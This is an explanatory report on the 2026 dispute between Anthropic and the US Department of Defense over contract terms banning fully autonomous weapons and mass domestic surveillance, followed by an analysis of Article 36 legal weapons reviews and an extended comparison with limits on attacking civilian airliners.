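# Contractual limits on military AI, and the acquisition of systems that could be used against civilians

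## The contract dispute and the terms it turns on

Contractual limits on military AI are terms in which the supplier of an AI system forbids an armed force to use it in certain ways. They became a public issue in the United States in February 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to drop two such limits and the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) moved to end its dealings with the company. One limit concerned weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, and the other concerned mass surveillance of Americans.

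Almost any capable military system could be used against civilians, and since before AI, armed forces have bought such systems while saying they won't use them that way. If a military says it will never use a system against civilians, should it buy the system freely, decline it, or sign a promise? Armed forces buy aircraft roughly freely, relying on law and the chain of command to restrain their use. Declining a system means giving up its legitimate uses too, which is a serious loss when the model that could sift a whole population's records also summarises intelligence reports. A signed promise keeps the legitimate uses, but someone has to word it and someone has to notice if the buyer breaks it, and a buyer that means what it says may resent being asked to sign.

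The 2026 dispute was about a promise to rule out the two uses. Both sides said they did not want either use, at least for now, but they could not agree on a contract.

### The terms

A *usage restriction* is a term in a contract or licence that forbids the buyer from using a product in certain ways. Until about 2024, the terms of service of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, banned all "military and warfare" use, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The ban bound OpenAI's customers, but the company had written it and was free to delete it, as it later did.

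A *hard limit*, or red line, is a usage restriction that applies even to lawful uses and that the buyer cannot waive alone. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons is an example. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that, contrary to many news reports, US policy does not prohibit such weapons, so the ban removes an option the Pentagon would otherwise have. A clause that forbade only illegal uses would not remove any lawful option, though it might give the supplier grounds to end the contract if the buyer broke the law.

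*Any lawful use* language, also worded "all lawful purposes", lets the government use a product for every purpose the law permits. The extract in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) first permits use of the system "for all lawful purposes" and then adds conditions. Without conditions, the permitted uses change with the law, so if Congress later legalises a practice, the supplier has already agreed to it.

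People use the phrase *fully autonomous weapon* for quite different machines. The usual starting point for defining it is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal policy better known as Directive 3000.09. Under it, a weapon counts as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from its operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a recent example, the V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025. It can reportedly find, choose and strike a target where jamming has cut every radio link.

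Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous because it homes in by itself on a target that a person picked. Ukraine's drones in Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 strike on airfields deep inside Russia, were partly autonomous in roughly this sense. Operators chose the target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight and detonate even after losing the signal.

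Operator-supervised weapons pick their own targets while a person watches and can stop them. The directive counts them as a kind of autonomous weapon, but *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), seems to leave them out, because it refers to weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely".

A military can also run the same drone as an autonomous weapon or a human-approved one without changing its hardware. The defence company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", meaning that the operator supervises. Just Security, citing a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, reports that in practice a person makes the final decision on whether to attack, so the military uses a potentially autonomous weapon as a human-approved one. A contract term about full autonomy therefore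 governs how soldiers configure and use a system at least as much as what the system is, and a supplier will find configuration and use harder to check. Israel's Harpy drone could already detect and destroy radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s. The question in 2026 was whether a general-purpose language model should choose the targets.

The 2023 text of the directive was in force throughout the dispute. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

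*Mass domestic surveillance* is the collection or analysis of data about a country's own residents at large, without individual suspicion, though its exact scope is disputed. In the example most relevant to the contract, Amodei noted that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that a capable model could automatically assemble them into a picture of everyone's life. The government could do this without intercepting any communications, and each purchase may be legal. Someone who thinks of surveillance as interception would probably not call this surveillance, so two parties could both promise never to conduct mass domestic surveillance and mean different things.

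### From the first contract to the ultimatum

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (CDAO, 2025). Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, which is the most the Pentagon may spend, not a sum it has promised. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to build prototypes. It listed "strict usage policies" among the reasons its model, Claude, suited national security work, so the Pentagon knew from the start that Anthropic set conditions.

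Anthropic's models were already running on classified networks, partly through Palantir, a company that builds data software for the military. By February 2026, Claude was the only AI model in use for the military's most sensitive work. That gave Anthropic more bargaining power than the size of the contract suggests, and it also gave the Pentagon a reason to worry about depending on one supplier's terms.

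On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy. Most of the Department of War (2026) memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the match between what a model does and what people intend it to do. Near the end, he directed the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave its acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which it buys AI services. The order named no company. The same paragraph includes an instruction against models with ideological "tuning", which suggests that Hegseth saw a supplier's limits on weapons and a supplier's political bias as much the same problem.

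The memo formally opened the renegotiation with Anthropic, according to Rinehart's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* (2026). The dispute reached the press in February. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* quotes an unnamed senior official on the Pentagon's practical objections. The official argued that there was considerable gray area around what the two exceptions covered, and that the military could not work with a supplier if it had to negotiate individual uses or if Claude might unexpectedly block one. This is a fair worry about vague limits, and the definitions above show where the gray areas would be. It is a weaker argument against having any limits, since the two sides could have tried to define them more closely.

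Hegseth brought five senior officials to a meeting with Amodei on Tuesday, February 24, including his deputy, Steve Feinberg, and the Pentagon's general counsel, Earl Matthews. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, Hegseth praised Claude, said he would let no company dictate the terms of operational decisions, and gave Anthropic until Friday evening to let the military use its model without the company's limits. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either cut ties and designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. The designation is a finding that a supplier threatens national security, and it bars the supplier from certain government work. The act lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. The government used it in the COVID-19 pandemic to get more ventilators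 and vaccines.

### The refusal and what each side said it wanted

Amodei refused on Thursday, February 26, and in his statement he gave different grounds for the two exceptions. He objected to the surveillance on principle, writing that using AI this way is "incompatible with democratic values" and that where it is legal, that is only because the law has not caught up. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because of the state of the technology. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's models are not reliable enough to power them and the safeguards they would need don't exist yet. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, and that it had not accepted. The weapons limit could therefore in principle expire, but nothing in the statement suggests that the surveillance limit could.

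He also called the Pentagon's two threats contradictory, since the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a security risk in one and Claude as essential to national security in the other. But the threats are not quite inconsistent. A government can need a product and distrust the company that controls it, which was roughly the Pentagon's complaint.

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, stated its position the same day. He wrote that the department wanted to use the model "for all lawful purposes" and set the deadline at 5:01 p.m. on Friday (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*). He added that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", and did not want to use AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement".

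Parnell conceded less than he appeared to. He called only the surveillance illegal. If he was right, lawful-use language would already exclude it and Anthropic's clause would be redundant; if Amodei was right that some of it is legal, the clause would prohibit surveillance that lawful-use language allows. His objection to the weapons was only that the department did not want them, and a later secretary of defense might. "Without human involvement" also covers less than it seems to. According to the Congressional Research Service, the human judgment that Directive 3000.09 requires is not manual control of the weapon but broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ it. A commander who sends out a drone to hunt for its own targets is involved in that sense. Parnell did not define his phrase and may have meant something stricter, but on this reading his assurance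 about weapons would rule out almost nothing that Anthropic was worried about.

Anthropic said it supported every lawful national security use apart from the two exceptions, and that to its knowledge these had not affected any mission. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use. Even if the exceptions had little immediate effect, they mattered as a precedent. Hegseth's memo called for one standard term across all AI suppliers, and an exception for Anthropic would have given the other three a reason to ask for their own.

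### February 27 and the days after

On Friday, February 27, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. "We don't need it, we don't want it", he wrote in a post quoted in Firstpost's *'Unprecedented': Anthropic responds to Hegseth's directive calling company a 'supply chain risk'*. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation, seven weeks into the 180 days that his memo had allowed. *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and demanded "full, unrestricted access" to its models "for every LAWFUL purpose".

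Anthropic replied the same day that it would go to court. Hegseth had implied that the designation would require anyone doing business with the military to stop doing business with Anthropic. The company's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) disputed this, saying that the statute covers only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts and that a contractor's other work is unaffected.

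Late that evening OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that OpenAI had reached an agreement for classified networks. Fortune (2026) reported that he had publicly backed Anthropic's stand hours before. In a post quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), Altman said the agreement reflected OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and for "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems". The terms resemble those the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for requesting, but they may differ in substance because the weapons limit applies only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI wrote that it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal, and that it had asked the Pentagon to offer the terms to every lab. On March 2 OpenAI published additional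 language on surveillance.

The formal letter of designation reached Anthropic on March 4, when the United States was already at war with Iran. The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the letter was narrow in scope and matched the company's reading of the statute. He repeated that Anthropic would challenge it in court and offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition. He also wrote that Anthropic's exceptions were about "high-level usage areas" and that operational decisions belonged to the military, a distinction on which the company's position depends.

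### What is on the record

The full text of the contracts is not public. In early March, The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only snippets of its deal. A lawsuit later produced more than 400 pages on the agreements with all four companies, many heavily redacted. The government had blacked out an entire section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February 27 amendment. The draft that Anthropic rejected is not public either. Anthropic said that the Pentagon's last offer came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". That may well be accurate, but outsiders cannot check it against the text, and a party that has to rely on a clause can see ordinary exceptions as loopholes.

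The subject of the negotiation is a little unclear. The Intercept reports that talks broke down over a follow-up deal to put Anthropic's technology on classified military networks, but Claude had been on such networks since 2024. The earlier access was probably through Palantir and other arrangements, and the follow-up would probably have been a direct agreement with the Pentagon's AI office.

The account of the February 24 meeting comes mostly from unnamed sources, although Amodei later confirmed the threats publicly and Parnell confirmed the deadline. The claim that one of Anthropic's three rivals had already accepted "all lawful purposes" before the meeting comes from a single unnamed official.

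The most damaging allegation against Anthropic concerns the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Axios reported that US forces used Claude in the operation, through Palantir. According to an official, an Anthropic executive then asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this, and Axios reported that Amodei denied it again to Hegseth in person. If the official was right, the Pentagon had some evidence that a supplier with two narrow limits would also second-guess individual operations. Otherwise, the Pentagon was acting on a fear about what such a supplier might do later. Neither side has published anything that settles which account is correct.

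## What the law requires before a military acquires a weapon

*The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Pentagon defended lawful-use language partly by arguing that existing law already governs what the military does. One rule in that law applies at the time of purchase. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances".

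The article is a single sentence and defines none of its key terms. Lawyers interpret it largely through a 1987 commentary on the Protocol and a 2006 guide to reviewing weapons, both published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but compliance looks poor. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to carry out reviews.

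### The steps of a review

A reviewer first works out whether Article 36 covers the item. On the usual reading, a weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, which are acts of violence against an adversary. A means of warfare is other equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability. A method of warfare is the way a force uses either, such as high-altitude bombing. Under the ICRC guide, reviews cover off-the-shelf purchases, weapons that are new only to the buyer, and old weapons with altered functions.

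The reviewer then looks at the weapon's technical description, its intended targets, the accuracy and failure rate of its targeting mechanism, the area it affects and the injuries it causes. The guide recommends giving reviewers the power to order tests. It also states that a buyer must finish its own review before signing the purchase agreement, and cannot rely on the manufacturer's view alone that the weapon is legal.

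The reviewer first checks whether a specific ban covers the weapon. Treaties or customary law (state practice that states accept as binding) prohibit poison, chemical and biological weapons, and lasers designed to blind, among others. A banned weapon fails the review however carefully the buyer plans to use it. If no specific ban applies, the reviewer turns to general rules. One prohibits weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injury beyond what military necessity justifies. Another prohibits inherently indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that users cannot aim at a specific military target or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual gives the example of the bombs Japan hung from free-floating balloons in the Second World War.

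Some rules depend on circumstances that a reviewer cannot know in advance. The rule of proportionality, for example, prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and commanders normally assess this separately for each attack. A reviewer can still notice when a weapon's blast is so wide that forces could hardly ever use it lawfully near a town.

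Lawyers disagree about whether a weapons review should consider public conscience. The Martens clause, which appears in several treaties, places people whom no specific rule protects under "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". The ICRC thinks reviewers should test new weapons against the clause. Buchan thinks state practice supports only a weaker role for it, as an aid to interpreting other rules, and the Pentagon also denies that it restricts anything by itself. The disagreement matters for autonomous weapons because most of the other tests would be of little help to someone who thinks it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill, however accurately it does so.

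The Protocol lets each state choose who reviews a weapon. Most states with a review procedure have put it under the defence ministry, which therefore reviews its own purchases, usually in secret. The reviewer can approve the weapon, reject it or approve it with conditions, which then go into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. The ICRC considers it difficult to justify buying a weapon without a favourable decision.

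A conditional approval can closely resemble a usage restriction. Buchan, for example, would let forces use an autonomous incendiary weapon against unoccupied buildings and vehicles, but not against people. But the state sets this condition for itself and can change it, and a supplier may never learn of it.

### The American version

The United States has not joined the Protocol and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law", but it reviews weapons as a matter of policy. This practice predates the Protocol. During the First World War, Army lawyers advised that new armour-piercing ammunition was lawful.

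Buchan thinks the United States also has a legal duty to check new weapons, though a narrower one. It has joined the Geneva Conventions themselves, which require states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the laws of war. In his view, a state cannot do that without checking new weapons before it fields them. Article 36 goes further, because it also applies during study and development and covers all the international law that binds the state.

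Two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe the current procedure in *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, published by the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war. Pentagon directives require a legal review of every new or modified weapon, and Directive 3000.09 applies the same review to autonomous weapons. Following the Law of War Manual, the lawyer considers whether the weapon's design would cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. If it passes, the lawyer considers any legal restrictions on that type of weapon and how the military plans to use it.

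The U.S. procedure is narrower than the one the ICRC recommends. The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) told a Stockholm research institute that its policy required reviews of weapons and weapon systems but not of methods of warfare as such, and that reviewers would not generally consider human rights law. The reviewing lawyer could recommend training or rules of engagement but could not unilaterally attach conditions to an approval. The department has since replaced some of the regulations behind those answers, so the details may have changed. The U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), for instance, expressly covers off-the-shelf purchases and cyber weapons.

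The Pentagon treats these requirements as policy, so it can change them. The reviews depend on military lawyers, and *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) reports that during the war with Iran, Hegseth ordered a second "ruthless review" of the Judge Advocate General's Corps, to which those lawyers belong. It does not say whether this affected weapons reviews. But a supplier that accepts lawful-use language because the military reviews its weapons is relying partly on a safeguard that its customer controls.

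### Why a fighter aircraft passes

The ICRC commentary almost directly addresses a buyer that says it will never attack civilians. A state has to determine whether the "normal or expected use" of a weapon would be unlawful, but does not have to foresee or analyse every misuse, because "almost any weapon can be misused in a way that would be prohibited".

Suppose an air force wants a fighter armed with guided missiles. No treaty bans the missiles, and they do not cause unnecessary suffering. A pilot can direct one at a particular aircraft, so they are not inherently indiscriminate, and the air force expects to use them against military aircraft. The same missiles could destroy an airliner. If a pilot did that deliberately, knowing that the airliner was civilian, the crime would be the choice of target. The commentary is explicit that when someone uses a precise weapon against civilians, the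 law prohibits that use, not the weapon itself.

An American lawyer might never review the aircraft, because the Navy and Air Force definitions in the Pentagon's 2017 answers exclude launch platforms such as aircraft. Under the Navy's text, the review covers the weapons they carry. The Air Force instruction also excluded legal issues about how forces use a weapon from the review, and left them to whoever plans the attack.

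This rule is sensible, since without it no army could buy a rifle, but much depends on what counts as "expected" use. According to the ICRC guide, a weapon's legality depends on how forces are likely to use it on the battlefield as well as on its design and stated purpose. If an air force planned to shoot down airliners, or perhaps if it had a record of doing so, a reviewer could not honestly treat that as a mere possibility of misuse. But the reviewer generally works for the ministry that wants the weapon, and will probably accept the ministry's stated plan as the expected use. A military can therefore more or less buy ordinary weapons on the basis of its own stated intentions, and other rules apply if it does not keep to them.

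### Whether a language model counts

A language model on a server does not injure anyone, so it is hard to call it a weapon by itself, but it can become part of one. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that a review of a missile system needs to cover a targeting sensor installed as part of it. Buchan treats the whole of Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, as a weapon because an unbroken chain runs from identifying an incoming rocket to intercepting it. A model that chose a drone's targets and launched its attacks would be part of a weapon in much the same way. The use that Anthropic's weapons limit excluded would therefore need a review on almost any reading of the law.

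Decision-support systems, which advise people who then decide, are harder to classify. Israel's Lavender system marks suspected militants as possible bombing targets, and its Gospel system marks buildings. Analysts check the results and officers make the final decision. Buchan concludes that both are means of warfare, because they help people find targets and so directly affect Israel's offensive capability. He would exclude systems that only map terrain or help a ship navigate.

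The Wire's *Why Pentagon's Blacklisting of Claude Exposes a Vacuum in International Humanitarian Law* describes the status of general-purpose models as still debated, and gives a functional argument for including them: a system that materially contributes to targeting decisions is a means of warfare, however many people are involved between its output and the strike. That test could also cover the search engines and spreadsheets that analysts use to choose targets. Buchan's exclusion of maps and navigation works for single-purpose software, but the same language model can summarise a weather report and rank targets. It probably makes more sense to classify each deployment than the model, which is difficult under a rule that applies when a state buys the model.

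Shoker and Dorsey report that US forces used language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. Under Buchan's test, those models were means of warfare, so a party to the Protocol would have had to review them. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so an American lawyer could conclude that no review was necessary. The Pentagon could fill this gap without a treaty or a statute. The U.S. Air Force (2011) once did something similar for hacking tools by requiring legal reviews of "cyber capabilities" as well as weapons.

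These rules do little about mass domestic surveillance. According to Buchan, software developed for the police needs a review once the state decides it has a military use. Article 36 does not require a new review when a military buys a system for war and later uses it to watch its own population in peacetime. If the expected use were mass surveillance during an armed conflict, Buchan would have the reviewer consider the right to privacy, but that right comes from human rights law, which American reviewers generally leave out.

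### What "normal use" means for a general-purpose model

A missile's normal use is fairly obvious from its design, but a language model is normally used for whatever people ask it to do. A contract for "all lawful purposes" does not narrow this down. If a reviewer took that phrase as the description of expected use, every product would pass, because the reviewer would only be checking whether lawful uses are lawful.

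To assess the model, the reviewer needs to know what task it will perform, what data it will see, who will check its answers and how long they will have. The ICRC guide already allows for this, since a weapon may pass review for one use and fail for another. Dorsey and colleagues recommend contract terms that clearly state permitted and forbidden uses, as well as Article 36 reviews adapted to AI. These measures would help each other, because a contract that specified the uses would give the reviewer something definite to examine.

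The exemption for misuse applies when a pilot deliberately attacks an airliner, but not when a model mistakes a school bus for a military vehicle on an ordinary mission. The model has then failed in normal use, and its accuracy and reliability are part of what a reviewer must assess. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), agree that states need not foresee every misuse, but argue that states must exercise greater diligence with systems that learn, because the results of learning may be unpredictable.

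Buchan explains why this diligence would be difficult. A system may do well in tests for reasons its developers cannot explain, or meet conditions missing from its training data, and an enemy may disguise a civilian object to provoke an attack on it. If technical experts cannot reassure the reviewer, he would consider restricting the system to defensive use or to stable environments, or requiring direct human control whenever it is deployed. Requiring direct human control would rule out fully autonomous weapons, as Anthropic's limit did. If none of these conditions were adequate, the reviewer might have to reject the system.

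The evidence for such a judgement is thin. Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey write that AI companies set most of their own safety standards, and that the tests that decide whether a model is safe to sell do not cover the law of war or military decision support. They would instead test the model together with its operators, its data, the command structure and the pace of operations. Some Israeli soldiers reportedly had 20 seconds to validate a target. A model that is good enough when an analyst has an hour to check its work may be dangerous at that speed, and testing the model alone would not reveal this.

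Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that these systems can operate within the law. Proof takes time, which could delay automation that protects civilians. The U.S. Department of Defense pointed out in 2017 that guided bombs hit fewer civilian objects than unguided ones, and that automatic defences against rockets give commanders more time before they have to fire back. Shoker and Dorsey answer that the public evidence that AI targeting reduces civilian deaths is poor and contested. Both points can be true, because steering a bomb to a chosen target is so different from proposing targets that success at one is little evidence of success at the other.

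### Whether every update needs a new review

Under the ICRC guide, a state should review a weapon again if a modification alters its function or if new evidence emerges about its performance or effects. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change. Giving software that defends a military's network the ability to pursue attackers into theirs is a material change, but making a drone lighter to save fuel is not. He rejects the view, which he attributes to some states and scholars, that AI systems need continuous review. Australia, for example, plans to continue reviewing autonomous weapons after they enter service.

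A new version of a language model fits neither of Buchan's examples. Its stated function may be the same, yet it may behave differently on thousands of tasks, doing better on some and worse on a few. Under the US Army's rule, a modification invalidates the earlier legal opinion if it substantially changes the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, so a lawyer could clear most new versions without a new review. Britain's published standard calls for a further review after any change in a system's "use or capability", which, read literally, would cover nearly every release.

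McKee and Colclough discuss a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and an autonomous weapon's sensors can no longer recognise the tanks. Soldiers might need to retrain the system within hours, and the Army's central review office could not keep up. The two officers suggest letting legal advisers in the field do preliminary reviews, or having headquarters approve a base system and commanders in the region review changes to it. They leave open when retraining should require a new review.

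Moving reviews closer to the front line would make them faster, but Buchan doubts that commanders and their lawyers will always have the technical knowledge to review AI, or access to experts who do. The problem is worse with a commercial model, because the people who know most about what changed between two versions usually work for the supplier.

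## The comparison with aircraft that could attack airliners

A weapons lawyer can approve a fighter that could be used for mass murder, because the legal test is the weapon's expected use. Pentagon officials used the comparison with aircraft to make a broader argument about what a supplier may ask of its customer. CBS News' *Hegseth demands full military access to Anthropic's AI model Claude* reports, citing sources, that Hegseth told Amodei at the February 24 meeting that Boeing has no say in how the Pentagon uses the planes it buys, and that the same should be true of Claude. Two days later, in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering who led the talks with Anthropic, said the military wanted to treat AI "like any other technology", and that if it used AI unlawfully, "that's on us".

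People outside the Pentagon accept much of this. In *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026), Jerry McGinn, who studies the defence industry at a Washington think tank, says contractors don't usually decide how the Pentagon uses their products, because the two sides would have to negotiate use cases for every contract. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, thinks the Pentagon treated Anthropic badly but calls the Pentagon's principle "entirely defensible". Raytheon does not choose the targets for its missiles, and Lockheed Martin does not choose the missions for its planes. If every supplier had a moral veto, corporate boards would shape military doctrine.

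These examples are about running operations, which Amodei agreed was for the military to decide. Anthropic wanted to exclude two kinds of use in advance. A fair comparison requires a use of aircraft that almost everyone would exclude, most obviously shooting down an airliner.

### The argument step by step

1. A fighter armed with guided missiles can destroy a passenger jet, and its manufacturer knows this.
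2. Air forces buy such fighters anyway, and manufacturers do not ask them to promise never to attack an airliner.
3. This is acceptable, because the buyer does not intend to attack airliners, and because the law and the chain of command forbid it.
4. A language model is like the fighter in every respect that matters. The buyer could use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but says it intends neither, and has to obey the law.

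Conclusion: the supplier of a language model does not need a promise either.

The second premise is true of manufacturers, but exported aircraft do come with conditions on their use. American law lets foreign governments use US-made weapons only for a short list of purposes, including legitimate self-defence and internal security. The US government, not Lockheed Martin, sets these conditions, and they don't apply to the US Air Force.

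The third and fourth premises rely partly on the buyer's account of its intentions, and people can draw opposite conclusions from that account. The Pentagon concluded that having a capability does not mean intending to use it, so no clause is necessary. When CBS News asked Michael why the military would not put the two exclusions in writing, he said that the law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses, and that at some point people had to trust the military to behave properly.

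The opposite conclusion is that an honest buyer loses nothing by making the promise and so should make it. If an air force refused to state in writing that it would not shoot down airliners, people would reasonably wonder why. Wiblin (2026) suggests that a far-sighted defense secretary might want the clause even if he trusted himself completely, because it could restrain a less scrupulous successor.

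Michael's answers leave it unclear whether the promise would have restricted the Pentagon. In the same interview he said that the military had to prepare for what China was doing, and so would never tell a company in writing that the military could not defend itself. If existing rules already barred both uses, a clause would have added little restriction; otherwise, the Pentagon was keeping an option open. The second reading is more plausible for autonomous weapons, and wanting to keep that option is defensible. But China is no reason to keep the option of watching Americans. Amodei made roughly this point in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, saying that domestic mass surveillance does not help the United States catch up with its adversaries.

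A more cynical argument against the clause is that an air force willing to kill 300 passengers would not hesitate to breach a contract. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* raises the same problem for AI. It is unsure of the answer, but guesses that Anthropic would refuse the order and that the Pentagon would struggle to enforce its demand, because it is hard to bring a contract lawsuit over classified actions. This assumes that the supplier finds out. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons under President Biden, goes further. He told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that anyone who expects the Pentagon to break the law has a reason not to do business with it at all, rather than an argument about autonomous weapons in particular.

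Horowitz is right that a contract clause wouldn't stop a lawless buyer. But a lot of misuse probably comes from officials who believe, often on a lawyer's advice, that they are acting legally. These officials read contracts, and a clause would give a doubtful military lawyer something to cite. Horowitz's argument would also count against treaties and criminal laws, which don't stop a determined state either.

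### What has restrained attacks on airliners

On September 1, 1983, a Soviet interceptor shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 near Sakhalin and killed all 269 people on board. The airliner, a Boeing, was flying from New York to Seoul by way of Anchorage and had strayed far off course into Soviet airspace. Soviet commanders thought it was an American reconnaissance plane. The interceptor's pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, said in interviews years later that he had seen two rows of windows and recognised a civilian type of plane. He reasoned that such a plane could be on a military mission, and he did not tell his controllers what he had seen, because they did not ask.

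A promise to the aircraft's manufacturer not to attack airliners would almost certainly have made no difference. The manufacturer belonged to the same state as the air force. The commanders did not think they were attacking an airliner, so they could have made the promise in good faith and still given the same order.

In response, the member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for air travel, agreed in May 1984 to add Article 3 bis to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. Under the article, states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, and must not endanger the people on board when they intercept one. It preserves states' rights under the UN Charter, which include self-defence. The amendment did not enter into force until October 1998, when enough states had ratified it. In February 1996, before it was in force,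 Cuban fighters shot down two small unarmed planes belonging to a Miami exile group and killed four people. The UN Security Council cited the article when it condemned the attack.

The German case makes it harder to argue that a government would give up nothing by making the promise. After the September 11 attacks, Germany's parliament passed an Aviation Security Act that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if hijackers were about to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. A democratic government with no ill will towards passengers had decided that it might need to do what the hypothetical clause would forbid. If the air force had signed such a clause, it would have needed an aircraft company's permission to carry out an order that the act allowed.

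On February 15, 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the power. It held that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground, because doing so treats them as mere objects and violates their dignity and right to life. It also held that the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in this way. The dignity objection did not apply to an aircraft carrying only attackers. In 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said that in an emergency he would give the order anyway. An association of German fighter crews advised its members to refuse it.

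The limits on attacking airliners therefore came from treaties, a court and the people who fly the aircraft, not from manufacturers. This partly supports Hegseth, because it shows that a system can have limits its supplier didn't set. But it also shows how much the third premise depends on other institutions. The comparison doesn't establish whether the law limits military AI as much, and a fully autonomous weapon, at least, may have no one in the pilot's role.

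### Whether someone can refuse

Amodei defended his weapons limit by arguing that fully autonomous weapons may remove constitutional protections in the military. In an interview quoted in Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* (2026), he said these protections depend on "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders". *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten, explains how this protection works. A leader who wants to fire on protesters or stage a coup needs many soldiers to cooperate, and some of them may refuse or may arrest the leader. Even before anyone refuses, that risk forces the leader to consider what the army, and the public it comes from, will accept. A leader with a robotic force that obeyed every order would not face that risk.

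The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building for the leaders of a coup, which collapsed within days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Tiananmen Square, but other commanders obeyed and the massacre went ahead. Osipovich fired despite his doubts. Refusal seems to work best when the order is plainly unlawful, the people receiving it have time to think, and the leader can't easily find someone else to carry it out.

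Horowitz replies that a responsible human would still have to activate a drone swarm and would answer for what it did. He also points out that nobody controls some existing missiles after launch, even if the enemy radar they are homing in on turns out to be on top of a school. Both points are correct, but they concern whether anyone is responsible, whereas Amodei was worried about how many people have to agree to an attack. He asked CBS News to imagine 10 million drones coordinated by one person or a small group. A leader who wants to commit a crime ten thousand times with crewed fighters needs thousands of pilots to go along with it, but a leader with Amodei's drones might not need anyone else to agree.

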